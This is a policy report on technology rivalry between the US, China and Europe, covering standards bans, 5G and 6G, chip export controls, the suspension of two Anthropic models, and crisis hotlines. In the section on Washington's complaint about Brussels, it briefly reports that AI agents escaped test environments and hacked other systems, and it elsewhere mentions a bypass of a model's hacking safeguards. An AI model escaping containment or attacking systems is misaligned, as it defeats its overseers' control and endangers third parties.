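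ETSI also cited the American experience with the Entity List, which is only partly comparable. The US rules made American engineers afraid to speak in meetings that Huawei still attended, whereas the European ban would exclude Huawei and leave European engineers free to talk. Europe would probably avoid the confusion the US rules caused in 2019, but it would still lose the excluded companies' technical knowledge, and those companies would have less reason to support the resulting standards.

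DIN's strongest argument was that the Commission can already stop a bad standard. A European standard carries its presumption of compliance only after the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission can refuse to list it, and ENISA can take part in the drafting and look for problems. These checks are more direct than a ban because they concern the text, not its author's nationality. But a late refusal may waste several years of work, and the checks fail if nobody notices the flaw.

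Both organisations also disliked the part of the proposal that would let ENISA write technical specifications itself. DIN feared that experts would have to divide their time between ENISA and the existing bodies, and that the European and international texts would drift apart. This provision, like the ban on Chinese companies, might therefore split standards.

DIN also claimed that any ban would conflict with the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which seems too confident. The agreement favours open standards work, but it also accepts national security as a legitimate aim of regulation. Whether a ban broke it would depend largely on how narrowly the EU wrote the ban.

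China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, submitted comments on 17 April calling "non-technical risk" highly subjective and arbitrary. The criticism is partly fair, because a company cannot change a country's laws by improving its product. But the Commission could hardly assess the risk of state interference by examining the product alone.

### What Parliament and the member states have done

Early discussions in the Council, where the member states' governments are represented, went slowly. By May 2026, several governments had reserved their position on how the EU would identify high-risk suppliers, and some had asked whether the EU treaties allowed the law in this form, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

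The governments then softened the rules on equipment. The Commission had wanted mobile operators to remove high-risk suppliers' components from key parts of their networks within 36 months. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reported in September that governments wanted the deadline to depend on the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives.

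At the end of November they went further and dropped the power to designate countries, according to a Politico report cited in Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). They feared that Beijing would retaliate against their trade. Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026) reported that regulators could still ban or remove individual companies' equipment. The Chinese chamber of commerce in Brussels welcomed the change, while Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, warned that the EU would lose influence if it did not name its adversaries.

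Neither Kitson nor Le Monde Informatique mentions the ban on standards work. The ban depended on the step that the governments have now abandoned, so it will need a new trigger to survive. The EU could apply it to companies it names individually. That would probably exclude Huawei, but a small Chinese software company with nothing held against it could still take part.

Parliament appears not to have voted yet. Its lead negotiator, Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Pirate in the Greens group, said in March that the EU should "decisively exclude" high-risk suppliers from critical digital infrastructure, according to the EESC's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026). Tar's *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says* (2026) reports that by August she also wanted member states to have more say in identifying those suppliers. She did not commit to a position on standards committees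 in either statement.

### Engineers who stopped inventing together

Standards grow out of research, and research teams may split up before standards diverge. In *Geopolitical Fragmentation and the Geography of 5G Innovation*, a study from the Finnish economics institute ETLA, Koski (2026) examined 106,117 patent applications for core 5G technology that 47 leading companies filed between 2010 and 2023. These made up about 70 per cent of worldwide applications in the field. Koski counted each invention once, by its earliest application, and recorded where its inventors were located. About 8.5 per cent of the applications had inventors in both the United States and China.

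A simple comparison of early and late years would not reveal much, because companies also changed their products and moved their laboratories for other reasons. Koski therefore asked whether the companies that had relied most on mixed teams cut them back most as such teams became rarer elsewhere. She first measured each company's exposure, meaning how thoroughly it had mixed Western and Chinese inventors in 2010 and 2011. For each later year she measured how far such mixing had declined among companies outside her sample, and called this decline the fragmentation shock. The basic equation is

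Y = β(exposure × shock) + μ + λ + ε.

For the result on American and Chinese inventors, Y is 1 if an application has inventors from both countries and 0 otherwise. The term μ removes lasting differences between companies, λ removes whatever affected all companies equally in a given year, and ε is what remains unexplained. If β is negative, exposed companies reduced their mixed teams more than others did.

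Koski found that a one-standard-deviation rise in fragmentation, measured as exposure multiplied by the shock, cut the likelihood of collaboration between American and Chinese inventors by 2.1 percentage points, or about a quarter of the average. Because of how the rise is measured, this figure does not describe a typical company in a typical year. With a standard error of 0.6 points, the plausible range is roughly 0.9 to 3.3 points. The estimated fall in collaboration between European and Chinese inventors was half a point, too small to distinguish from no change.

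The decline was most consistent among Chinese companies. Other Asian companies showed a similar but weaker pattern, and European companies mainly reduced the share of inventors from rival countries. American companies showed no clear change. That is odd if the Entity List was the main cause, because it restricts American companies most directly.

This may be because most mixed teams were made up of employees of the same multinational company. Even at the peak, Chinese and Western companies jointly applied for fewer than 2 per cent of the patents. The Entity List made it harder for an American company to work with Huawei, but not to run its own laboratory in Beijing. Two months after the listing, Huawei cut about 600 of the 850 jobs at Futurewei, its American research arm. Such cuts would reduce the number of mixed teams in a Chinese company even if American companies changed nothing.

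Koski's results do not isolate the effect of the Entity List, and she does not claim that they do. She studies the effects of a fall in collaboration, which could have many causes. Political tension is a likely cause, because exposed and unexposed companies followed similar paths before 2018 and diverged afterwards. But the decline in mixed teams was sharpest between 2020 and 2022, when the pandemic had stopped most travel between China and the West. Travel bans would affect companies with international teams most, so controlling for yearly effects common to all companies cannot remove the bans' influence.

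Patents are also a poor measure of whether a standard has split, because they record who invented something, not what a committee agreed to use. Many patented ideas never enter a standard, and one standard can contain the inventions of companies that never worked together. 5G, for example, includes both the codes that Qualcomm favoured and those that Huawei favoured. Fewer shared inventions may mean fewer personal ties between engineers and harder negotiations later, but Koski did not study either effect.

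### One 5G standard, sold in regional versions

Two standards are separate if a product built for one cannot work with the other unless its maker adds a second system. A single standard can have regional variants, which share a core but differ in options such as radio frequencies. Separate standards are far more expensive than variants, which a manufacturer can usually handle with a few extra parts or a change of settings.

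Mobile networks were more divided before the present rivalry than they are now. For 3G, China Mobile used a Chinese-backed standard called TD-SCDMA, European operators used a second standard, and several American operators used a third. A phone made only for the European system could not use China Mobile's 3G network. For 4G, nearly all operators adopted a single standard, LTE, which had two ways of dividing the radio spectrum. China mainly promoted one of them, but many phones could use either.

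India's standards body developed a version of 5G called 5Gi, intended for better coverage in villages, and the ITU recognised it separately. 3GPP then added its main features to the common specifications. A phone bought in the United States uses the same 5G standard as Chinese networks, but it may miss some signals in China or connect more slowly there because governments allow different frequencies.

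The market for 5G equipment has split much more than the standard, which Huawei helped to write. Governments that want Huawei out of their networks benefit from this shared standard. Britain, for example, can order its operators to replace Huawei's equipment without customers having to replace their phones, because Ericsson and Nokia build to the same specifications.

Exclusion may have encouraged Chinese companies to develop a separate standard for short-range wireless. In May 2019 the Wi-Fi Alliance, which certifies Wi-Fi products, briefly restricted Huawei's participation. In September 2020 Huawei and other Chinese companies founded an alliance to develop what became NearLink, an alternative to Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. The order of events fits the consortia's warning to the Commerce Department, though Huawei also had commercial reasons for wanting its own technology. NearLink has not yet replaced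 Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, which Huawei's phones still support.

### 6G work and the fight over test laboratories

Chinese and Western companies are developing 6G in 3GPP, the same body in which they developed 5G. The regional organisations that make up 3GPP, including those of China, Europe and the United States, committed to a common 6G specification in December 2023. The ITU's members had agreed that year on what 6G should be able to do. 3GPP engineers began technical studies in 2025, and companies hope to sell 6G equipment from about 2030.

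Some governments have tried to influence 6G standards from outside the standards bodies. In February 2024 the United States, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and five others endorsed shared principles for 6G, such as security and open, compatible designs. China was not one of the ten. The governments did not create another standards body, and their companies still have to win agreement in 3GPP, where Chinese members might have enough votes to block a proposal.

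Radio frequencies are a more likely source of differences. In 2020 the United States opened the whole 6 GHz band to Wi-Fi and similar uses, while in 2023 China set aside the upper part for mobile networks. A Chinese 6G phone may therefore use frequencies that American networks cannot. Manufacturers already handle regional variants of this kind. A real split would deprive companies of a worldwide market and patent holders on both sides of royalties, so they have strong reasons to avoid one. A government could still impose a split before the specifications are finished.

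The United States has begun to treat product testing separately from standards writing. A phone or router needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission before it can be sold in the country, and the commission estimated that laboratories in China tested about three-quarters of such devices. In May 2025 it voted to stop recognising laboratories owned or controlled by organisations that it considers a security risk, including those on the Entity List. That September it began to withdraw recognition from several laboratories with Chinese state owners.

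The US Federal Communications Commission no longer trusts some Chinese laboratories to report test results honestly, so manufacturers have to repeat the tests or move them elsewhere. This raises costs without creating a second standard, because a router must still meet the same American limits on interference whether its maker tests it in Shenzhen or in Texas. The damage could be greater if China responded by refusing American test results, because companies would then have to pay for the same tests twice.

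### AI standards with a shared vocabulary and different duties

AI standards can diverge more easily than mobile network standards because most of them define terms or describe how companies should manage risks, rather than making machines work together. A chatbot in Paris does not need to exchange signals with one in Beijing, so a second standard adds paperwork and tests, but both products still work.

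The main international committee on AI standards is a joint committee of ISO and the IEC. American and Chinese experts both take part, and ANSI runs the secretariat. When the United States added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, the committee's chairman, Wael William Diab, was a Huawei employee, but the committee continued its work. In December 2023 ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, which explains how an organisation should manage its use of AI, and China adopted it as a national standard the next year.

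The EU could not rely on ISO/IEC 42001 for its AI Act because the standard lets an organisation set its own objectives and decide which risks it will accept. The Act requires companies to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever their own objectives. In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, such as human oversight and data quality. Their joint committee has adopted some international texts, including one on AI terms, and is writing others itself. It missed the first deadline, in April 2025.

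China has its own standards where its law requires something that foreign law does not. For example, its cybersecurity standard for generative AI requires companies to test whether a chatbot refuses questions that break Chinese rules on political content. An international committee with European members would probably not agree to that requirement, even if the governments trusted one another.

These standards for legal duties are built partly on a shared vocabulary. They are separate mostly because the legal systems differ. Distrust would matter more if the EU revived its ban. Cybersecurity is one of the ten subjects in the Commission's AI request, so Article 100(4)(a) as first proposed could also exclude Chinese companies from part of the work on the AI Act.

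## Why China and European governments distrust the United States

The European plan to keep Chinese companies out of cybersecurity standards is meant to guard against China, but Chinese officials see the United States as the danger and suspect that it wants to hold their country back. European governments have had their own reasons to doubt the United States since 2013, although most of them are its allies. They worry more that it will use its access to their data and its control over their software without asking them.

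### A pause that would preserve the ranking

Chinese leaders worry that American talk of AI safety is a pretext for keeping a technological lead, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). As early as 2012, Wang Jisi wrote that many people in China expected Washington to stop emerging powers, and China in particular, from achieving their goals.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, renewed Chinese distrust of the United States on 12 September 2026 by calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. He had also advocated blocking sales of chip-making equipment to China and cracking down on chip smuggling. Chinese state media denounced the proposed slowdown as a ploy to delay China's progress.

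The Chinese objection has some merit even if Amodei was sincere. By one estimate, China has a seventh of America's computing power. If both countries paused, the United States would keep its lead, and tighter chip controls could widen it.

American officials have said publicly that they want to stay ahead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". But his answer also counts against the Chinese theory that Washington uses safety talk to preserve its lead, since he had a good chance to do that and turned it down. The US government has pursued its lead openly, mainly through export controls.

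China has often asked the United States to ease its controls on chips as a condition for discussing AI. An adviser to the Chinese government said this might be changing, because Chinese companies had released a run of impressive models since April. If so, the controls would still be a grievance, but a smaller obstacle to talks.

### Chip controls from 2022 to the remote-access rule

The US Commerce Department introduced the main controls on exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China on 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) is the official record. US officials said China was using such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights.

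The United States has since relaxed some of its controls on chip exports to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips and began judging applications case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register. Buyers also had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

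Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could get around the controls by renting remote access to chips in Malaysia or Singapore. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) names Megaspeed International, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of selling such access to Chinese customers.

Under a rule released on 16 November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits it handles in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach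 the threshold, while companies train frontier models on many thousands. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on to China. Users headquartered in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting requirements. A Singaporean company therefore faces a restriction that an American competitor in Singapore does not, which helps Beijing argue that Washington is protecting American industry as well as national security.

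China's foreign ministry called the U.S. chip rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two governments had agreed, as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said Washington had departed from the "important consensus" between Trump and Xi, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry named a promise about chips that the United States had broken.

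The timing was still provocative, because the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. American politics may explain the timing better than a wish to embarrass Xi. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a week earlier. The scandal concerned an alleged relationship with a Chinese spy, though Beijing denied that the woman was a spy, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026). Congress was likely to ask hard questions about chips reaching China, so the administration had a reason to act quickly.

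According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, so Chinese negotiators could hardly blame it on a hawkish Commerce Department acting alone. Treasury Secretary Bessent was also leading the trade talks with China. Beijing therefore has reason to doubt either his goodwill, if he wanted the rule, or his ability to deliver what he promises, if he accepted it because of pressure at home.

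### Washington's reasons, and how far they reach

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the November rule as closing a gap in existing controls. That is a reasonable defence, since a ban on selling chips does little if the buyer can rent the same chips elsewhere. But Morrison Foerster considers the bureau's claims about whether earlier rental deals were legal "contestable". A Chinese company that believed its contract was lawful would naturally see the rule as a new restriction.

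The US government also has complaints about Chinese AI companies. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and the National Security Agency accused them of systematically extracting data from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. This practice, called distillation, uses one model's answers to train another. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation was standard in the industry. Two days later Anthropic said that people in China's armed forces and defence companies had entered weapons plans into its Claude model through Chinese services. In October the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry opposed the order, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

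If Anthropic's account is right, it supports the claim that Chinese military users benefit from advanced AI. It does not justify every part of the November rule, which covers any large Chinese customer, including one that forecasts rainfall. US officials can answer that they cannot reliably tell what a rented chip is computing, and that Beijing could demand a civilian company's results. Both arguments are plausible, but they would justify restricting almost any Chinese company, so Beijing has reason to think that good conduct would not earn its companies access.

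### Chen Yixin on American models

Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, called AI a new arena of "strategic rivalry among major powers" in an essay published on 13 September 2026 in the journal of the country's internet regulator. The quotation comes from Cowhig's (2026) translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*.

*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that Chen put the threat to the Communist Party's political control first on his list of six risks. He wrote that "hostile forces" were using AI to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. He named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He warned that some countries could now find software flaws quickly and link them into complete attacks on China's critical infrastructure, but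 he did not say that anyone had used either model against China.

American companies and officials had supplied much of the evidence for his fear. Anthropic limited access to Mythos because of its hacking ability, and in June the US government barred foreigners from a related model on security grounds. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned the same month that frontier AI could change cyber operations within months. A model that finds flaws can also help repair them, but Anthropic does not sell to companies under Chinese control. From Beijing's point of view, Chinese networks face the risk from these models without the defensive benefit that Americans get.

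Chen did not discuss China's own offensive hacking, although Martin describes leaked documents that appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. Chen's complaints about rumours and foreign "closed-source ecosystems" also serve the party's interests in censorship and in exporting Chinese models. Still, his concern about hacking seems sincere, because Western intelligence agencies share it. The two governments may even be able to discuss it, though each would have to talk about tools it might want to use.

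### The Snowden disclosures and two court rulings

European distrust began in June 2013, when Edward Snowden's documents showed that the US National Security Agency was collecting foreigners' communications from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook. That October, German officials said the agency might have monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, and she replied that spying among friends was unacceptable. German prosecutors dropped their inquiry in 2015 because they lacked evidence that would stand up in court.

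European governments were both victims of surveillance and participants in it. Britain's signals intelligence agency ran its own mass surveillance and shared results with the Americans, and Germany's foreign intelligence service helped the National Security Agency spy on European targets. The governments' outrage was therefore partly for show, and they had more reasons than the courts to let the matter drop.

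Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data regulator that Facebook was sending his information to a country whose agencies could read it. Facebook relied on Safe Harbour, an arrangement under which US companies promised to follow European privacy principles. In October 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down, holding that giving authorities general access to the content of people's messages violated the essence of the right to privacy. In July 2020 the court struck down Safe Harbour's replacement, Privacy Shield, because US surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and Europeans had no effective way to challenge it in court.

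The EU's Court of Justice asked whether US law limited what US agencies could do and whether an ordinary person could enforce those limits. Joe Biden tried to meet this test in 2022 by restricting surveillance and creating a special court for foreigners' complaints. A third EU-US data agreement followed in 2023.

In January 2025 Trump removed the Democratic members of a board that oversees surveillance, leaving it with too few members to act. That September the EU's General Court upheld the 2023 data-transfer agreement, but it judged American law as it stood when the Commission approved the agreement, before the dismissals. Philippe Latombe, the French MP who brought the case, appealed. Europeans can take only limited comfort from an assurance that rests on one president's order, because the next president can weaken it.

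### Services that another country can switch off

Europeans depend on American companies to carry and store their data. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70 per cent of the European cloud market in 2025, and European providers about 15 per cent. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from US companies even if it is stored in Europe. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval, but said this had not happened.

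Governments also worry about losing a service altogether. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and the Associated Press later reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. The details are disputed, but the case led European officials to ask how their own ministries would work if Washington ordered a company to cut them off.

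American chip policy had raised a similar concern. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration proposed a worldwide licensing system that gave ten EU countries almost unrestricted access to advanced AI chips and capped sales to the other 17, including Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the system and formally cancelled most of it in the November 2026 rule.

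### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Fable 5 had been released three days earlier, and access to the more powerful Mythos 5 was already tightly limited. By several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026).

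The order restricted access by nationality, regardless of location. It barred a French engineer in San Francisco and Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models, but not an American in Paris. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against hacking. It had reviewed a demonstration, which found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, and the department did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge whether the order was justified. The department lifted the order on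 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

Most foreign users lost little, since they went without a very new product for less than three weeks, as Americans did. But the order applied to Germans and Britons just as it did to Russians and Chinese. The terms Anthropic described made no exception for allied governments or their testers, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release.

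Two days after the order, the European Commission was still working out how it affected Europeans, which suggests that Washington had not consulted it. APA's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026) reports a spokesman as saying that such measures should not discriminate against partners, and that the episode showed again why Europe had to strengthen its technological sovereignty. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, said that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) quoted her at length, perhaps because Beijing makes the same complaint.

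Later decisions did little to reassure foreign governments. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations vetted by the US government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that in August the administration reportedly finalised its "voluntary framework" for testing new models but did not publish it. A European hospital or ministry that builds a service on an American model therefore cannot read the rules that might interrupt that service.

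### Washington's complaint about Brussels

American officials have long said that the EU's digital rules single out US companies. The Digital Markets Act, which stops the largest platforms from favouring their own services, applies to seven companies, five of them American. In 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Act. That August Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on countries with such rules or digital taxes, and to restrict exports of American chips to them. In December 2025 his government barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the rules, from entering the United States.

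EU rules do burden American companies, but this does not prove bias. The Digital Markets Act selects companies by size, and few European companies are large enough. Besides American companies, it covers Booking, which is based in Amsterdam but has an American parent, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, partly for sending Europeans' data to China. However, EU lawmakers knew which companies the size thresholds would cover when they chose them.

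AI is now part of the dispute. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported, in a story that Reuters carried, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the Commission investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought a research exemption might protect such tests.

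An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can attack a computer in Lyon, so the European Commission has a reason to investigate how it got out. US officials could still see the investigation as harassment, and might note that Brussels demanded access to Anthropic's models in June. It is consistent for Brussels to want access to the models and also want someone to check that they are safe. The companies may have to answer to two governments that doubt each other's motives.

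### What Europeans told pollsters

Public opinion affects what ministers can defend to voters, although polls do not measure whether one government trusts another. In November 2025 the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, asked nearly 26,000 people in 21 countries whether they saw the United States as an ally that shared their interests and values, a necessary partner, a rival or an adversary. In the EU countries it covered, 16 per cent chose "ally", 20 per cent chose "rival" or "adversary", and most of the others chose "necessary partner".

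The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed about 28,000 adults in 24 countries outside the United States between January and April 2025. It asked whether they had confidence in Trump and in Xi to do the right thing in world affairs. In ten high-income countries, several of them European, the median share expressing confidence was 24 per cent for Trump and 22 per cent for Xi. A year earlier, 53 per cent had expressed confidence in Biden.

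Pew also asked people in 25 countries, including the United States, whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. The median share expressing trust was 53 per cent for the EU, 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Only ten of the countries are in Europe, so the medians are a rough guide to European opinion. Fieldwork for both polls ended before the order to Anthropic.

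These results suggest that confidence in the United States has fallen much further than confidence in China has risen. Voters who think as little of Trump as of Xi may want European rules and suppliers without wanting Chinese ones.

### Has any European government moved closer to Beijing?

European governments sided with China in the February 2026 vote on the UN's AI panel, but it was Washington that had changed its position.

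Serbia, Belarus and Georgia, none of them EU members, have joined the AI organisation that China founded in Shanghai. Distrust of Washington is a poor explanation for Serbia's choice, because the country already had close ties to China, and Huawei was supplying surveillance cameras to Belgrade by 2019. Within the EU, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary was the friendliest to Chinese technology companies, and Orbán was also one of Trump's closest European allies.

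France and Germany have tried to reduce their dependence on both the United States and China, and held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025. Days before the summit, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Germany would allow no Chinese components in its 6G networks. European data regulators have also been wary of Chinese AI. Italy's regulator blocked the DeepSeek chatbot in January 2025, and Berlin's regulator asked Apple and Google that June to remove it from their German app stores.

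European companies may move towards China faster than their governments do. Stratfor argues that American limits on exporting models could help Chinese competitors sell abroad. Many Chinese models are free to download, and no foreign government can switch off a copy that runs on a company's own computers. A company in Milan might choose one for that reason, without trusting Beijing or wanting Chinese rules.

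The strongest evidence of a shift in policy is that EU governments backed away from designating whole countries as cybersecurity concerns, but they reportedly did so because they feared Chinese retaliation. Distrust of the United States may have contributed indirectly, since a government already facing American tariff threats has more reason to avoid a trade dispute with China.

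## Warning channels and official talks between rivals

When a power grid fails, a government that distrusts its rival will wonder whether it is under attack. An incident channel is an agreed line by which one government warns another of a serious accident or attack, so that the other can rely less on guesswork. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set one up for AI. Older channels, some between governments on far worse terms, give an idea of what it will need.

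### Before anyone picks up the phone

An incident channel needs people on duty at both ends. An official who first has to find out whom to call may lose hours, so each government should name the post, if not the person, in advance. The two governments also have to agree on a list of events that require a message. Without one, officials embarrassed by an accident can tell themselves it was too small to report.

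The person who answers a warning channel needs the authority to respond usefully, or quick access to someone who has it. The government that receives a warning also needs a reason to believe it, which is probably the hardest part to arrange, because a government that had just launched a deliberate attack would also want its victim to think it was an accident.

### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened that August. It carried written messages between teleprinters, because leaders speaking through interpreters might misunderstand each other or answer in haste. Each government promised to keep its end working at all times and to deliver messages promptly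 to its leader. Operators sent test messages every hour so they would soon notice a broken line.

On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and killed 34 of its crew. American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship, and Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why, in case Soviet commanders thought the United States was entering the war. Soviet vessels were following the American fleet, so Moscow could soon check whether the aircraft did what Johnson had said.

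Even when the hotline between Washington and Moscow worked perfectly, it could not make a false message believable. In December 1979 Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, and Carter said publicly that this was untrue.

In 1971 the two governments had also promised to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The weapon's owner had to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless. This agreement is the closest Cold War precedent for a channel on AI accidents, but officials can recognise a nuclear detonation much more easily than an AI model that has begun to misbehave.

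### Rules for two navies

American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely in the 1960s and sometimes collided. The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 set rules for captains, which reduced the number of incidents that either side had to explain. Captains could not aim guns or missile launchers at the other navy's ships in a mock attack, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. After an incident, the navies exchanged information through their attachés in Moscow and Washington. Officers from both sides also met every year to review complaints.

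Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop. The rules had prevented reckless behavior better than they prevented actions ordered by Moscow. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about whether foreign warships could pass through Soviet coastal waters.

The agreement needed little trust because a captain could see for himself whether a Soviet destroyer had turned away, and neither navy wanted to lose a ship by accident. AI companies also want to avoid accidents, but a government cannot watch a foreign company's agent (a model that acts on computers by itself) so directly.

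### Unanswered calls in 2001 and 2023

The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct telephone line since 1998, and their defence ministries since 2008, but getting an answer has been difficult. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing at a Chinese air base. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, yet Chinese officials did not return his calls. About twelve hours passed before he met anyone from the foreign ministry. China released the crew after 11 days.

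The most likely explanation is that Chinese officials below the top leadership lacked the authority to talk before their leaders had settled on a position. They had little to gain by doing so and a good deal to lose if they said the wrong thing, so better equipment would not have helped.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said the balloon was for spying, while Beijing said it was a weather balloon blown off course. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart straight after the shootdown, but China's defence ministry declined. It explained a few days later that the American use of force had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

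American officials think a crisis line should work no matter who caused the crisis. The Chinese government has often treated military contact as something a country may withhold when offended. It suspended several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and agreed to resume them only in November 2023. Some Chinese analysts also argue that dependable crisis lines would encourage the American military to take more risks with its ships and aircraft near China's coast. That argument is coherent, but without dependable lines China is exposed to the same misunderstandings as the United States.

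Calls between the American and Chinese militaries have sometimes gone through. In October 2020 and January 2021 Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Milley assured Li that none was coming. The two men had known each other for years, which may have given Li more reason to believe him.

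### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI between their governments, and the first took place in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign-policy officials.

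That description may be slightly unfair to the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the state planning agency all took part in supporting roles. Washington hoped to use the talks to manage particular risks, while Beijing seemed to see AI much as it had seen climate change, as a subject on which cooperation might steady the whole relationship.

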